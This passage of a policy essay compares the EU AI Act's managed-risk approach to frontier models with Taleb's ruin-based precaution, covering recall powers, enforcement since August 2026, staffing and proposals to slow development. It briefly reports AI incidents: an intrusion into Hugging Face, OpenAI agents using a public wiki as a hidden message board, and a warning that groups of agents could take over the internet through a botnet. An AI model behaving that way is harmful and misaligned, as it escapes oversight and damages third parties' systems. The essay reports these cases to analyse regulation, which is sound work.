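
The two approaches are closest in the Commission's power to have a model taken off the market. *Article 93* of the Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model when "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may also request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at Union level. Before making a request, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the case.

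The Commission can thus reach the same result as Taleb's rule, but it has to find a reason to act. This difference matters most when nobody understands the danger yet. A regulator who suspects that a model could help design a new kind of pathogen, but cannot substantiate it, would have a weak case under Article 93. Under ruin-based precaution, the same uncertainty would count against the developer if the suspicion was plausible.

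Recall also works better for some harms than for others. Taleb and colleagues mention thalidomide and Vioxx, two medicines whose dangers specialists had missed. Both harmed many patients, but they could do no further damage once people stopped taking them. A virus would keep spreading even after a recall of the AI model that helped design it. Taleb and colleagues conclude that a recall comes too late for systemic risks. A recall could still prevent a second attack if the developer controlled every copy of the model.

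### Enforcement since August 2026

Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the duties had applied for a year before the Commission could investigate providers, order corrective measures or impose fines. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the intrusion into Hugging Face.

The Commission can now evaluate a model even before release, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company with a worldwide turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore have to pay €600 million. According to KIberblick, the Commission can also fine a company for refusing access to a model or for giving incomplete or misleading answers.

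On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, mainly ones not already in informal contact with it, KIberblick reports. Some requests concerned safety and security, others copyright and transparency. The Office has also set up tools for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler.

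The Commission's response to the summer's incidents became firmer over the following weeks. On 7 September it confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. A spokesman would not say when the report arrived. The date matters because the Act requires prompt reporting, and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the activity weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

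In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The Office sent these requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. Reports up to early December describe questions, tests and warnings, but no fine, restriction or recall.

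Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes prototypes that are not yet on the market, and one of the two models in the Hugging Face intrusion was a research prototype. But Article 55 requires providers to address risks that arise from a model's development. The Commission therefore has a stronger case for applying the Act to a model already on sale in the EU than to a prototype that OpenAI might never have released.

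If the Act does not cover prototypes, its duties begin too late for harm that starts in a laboratory. The Code covers development and internal use, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Commission's legal powers.

Enforcement also depends on staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the powers took effect. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) puts the new team at 38, roughly one for each provider that received a request in August. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 to implement the Act as a whole. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

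Under the Act, a dangerous model stays on sale if regulators have too few staff to find the flaw in the company's reasoning. If companies needed approval before selling a model, the same shortage would keep dangerous models off the market, but it would also delay harmless ones.

### The objection to managed risk

Critics of managed risk object that companies judge the dangers of their own products, and that their incentives are worst for the most extreme dangers, because a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a model would earn its developer €10 billion but has a one in a thousand chance of causing €100 trillion of damage. The expected damage to society is €100 billion. If the developer is worth €500 billion, its own expected loss is only €0.5 billion, so it would profit on average from releasing the model, even though the expected damage to society is ten times what the model would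 earn.

Fines do little to change this calculation, since they are limited too and nobody would collect one after ruin. Taleb and colleagues made a similar complaint about executives at the seed company Monsanto, who they said had financial incentives to focus on quarterly profits rather than long-term global effects.

Risks that seem small to each company can also add up. The experts who drafted the safety chapter expected 5 to 15 providers to have systemic-risk duties. If 15 providers each accepted an independent 0.1% annual chance of causing ruin, the chance that at least one would cause it would be about 1.5% a year and 14% over ten years. The Code requires each company to judge the overall systemic risk from its model, but its rules on accepting risk don't require anyone to add up the risks from different companies.

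Defenders can answer that developers know their models best, and that their executives would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else. The Code also makes companies explain their reasoning to a regulator that can challenge it. This is a good answer for dangers that tests can measure. But for rare disasters, an honest company and an overconfident one might produce equally convincing reports, and years could pass before anyone learned which was right.

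The Commission could reduce the problem by setting a combined maximum for the gravest risks and dividing it among providers. A yearly limit of 0.01% shared equally by ten companies would allow each 0.001%. But a limit is useful only if people can estimate the risk, and nobody can yet measure such small probabilities for a general-purpose model.

### The objection to refusal

Refusal causes losses that managed risk avoids. If a model could save 100,000 lives a year through earlier diagnosis, a six-month delay would mean 50,000 deaths it could have prevented. Taleb and colleagues could reply that this loss, however terrible, is limited, unlike ruin. Their reply is strongest when a delay would produce the missing proof of safety. If no test could ever provide near-certainty, the delay would never end and the loss would keep growing.

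Another objection is that development might move elsewhere. If only the EU refused a model, its developer could sell it in other countries. Europeans would lose the benefits but would still be exposed to a virus someone designed with the model.

Whether a refusal reduces the total risk depends on how other developers respond. Suppose three companies each pose an independent 0.1% risk of ruin a year, for a total of about 0.3%. If one stops and the others carry on as before, the total falls to about 0.2%. But if the other two hurry to win its customers and each doubles its risk, the total rises to about 0.4%. A refusal that stopped the most careful company would be especially unwise if its customers then moved to a careless one.

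This objection is weaker than it first appears, because the EU's market is large enough to give companies a reason to meet its conditions. A refusal by the EU could also encourage other governments to adopt similar rules. But it is still a serious objection to the idea that a regulator can guarantee safety by refusing, because a refusal protects people from cross-border harm only if it reduces dangerous development worldwide.

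### Proposals to slow down or set limits

Some people in the industry have proposed something between continued release and a complete stop. In July 2026, more than a thousand people at AI laboratories asked for a mechanism to control the pace of development. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He wanted companies to keep developing models, but to take enough time to make each one safe and to let outside evaluators confirm that they had done so.

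Amodei was mainly worried about groups of AI agents working together. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that he thought such a group could take over the internet within six to twelve months, using a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm would propagate, since the agents would spread from machine to machine. It would be ruin only if people could never regain control and the damage to society were permanent.

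Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting evaluators who would work inside the company, with nearly the same access as its own risk staff and the freedom to publish their findings. He also asked the US government for an antitrust exemption so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Without one, companies that agreed to slow down together might break competition law, while a company that slowed down alone could lose its customers to the others.

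Constantin points out that much of what Amodei described has been law in the EU since August 2025, although Amodei's post did not mention Europe. This is true of testing, risk reduction and incident reporting. But Article 55 does not require anyone to develop models more slowly, and it applies to each provider separately, so it does not solve the problem of competition. Evaluators based inside a company could also notice problems earlier than those who get access only after release.

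The shared limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November come closer to Taleb's burden of proof, because a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. But the company could continue without such proof until it reached a limit, and "adequate" is a lower standard than near-certainty. The proposal also doesn't specify who would check the safeguards. If each company judged its own, the limits would have the same weakness as the Code's tiers. If an independent body had to approve them before the company could continue, development would stop at each limit until the body gave its approval.
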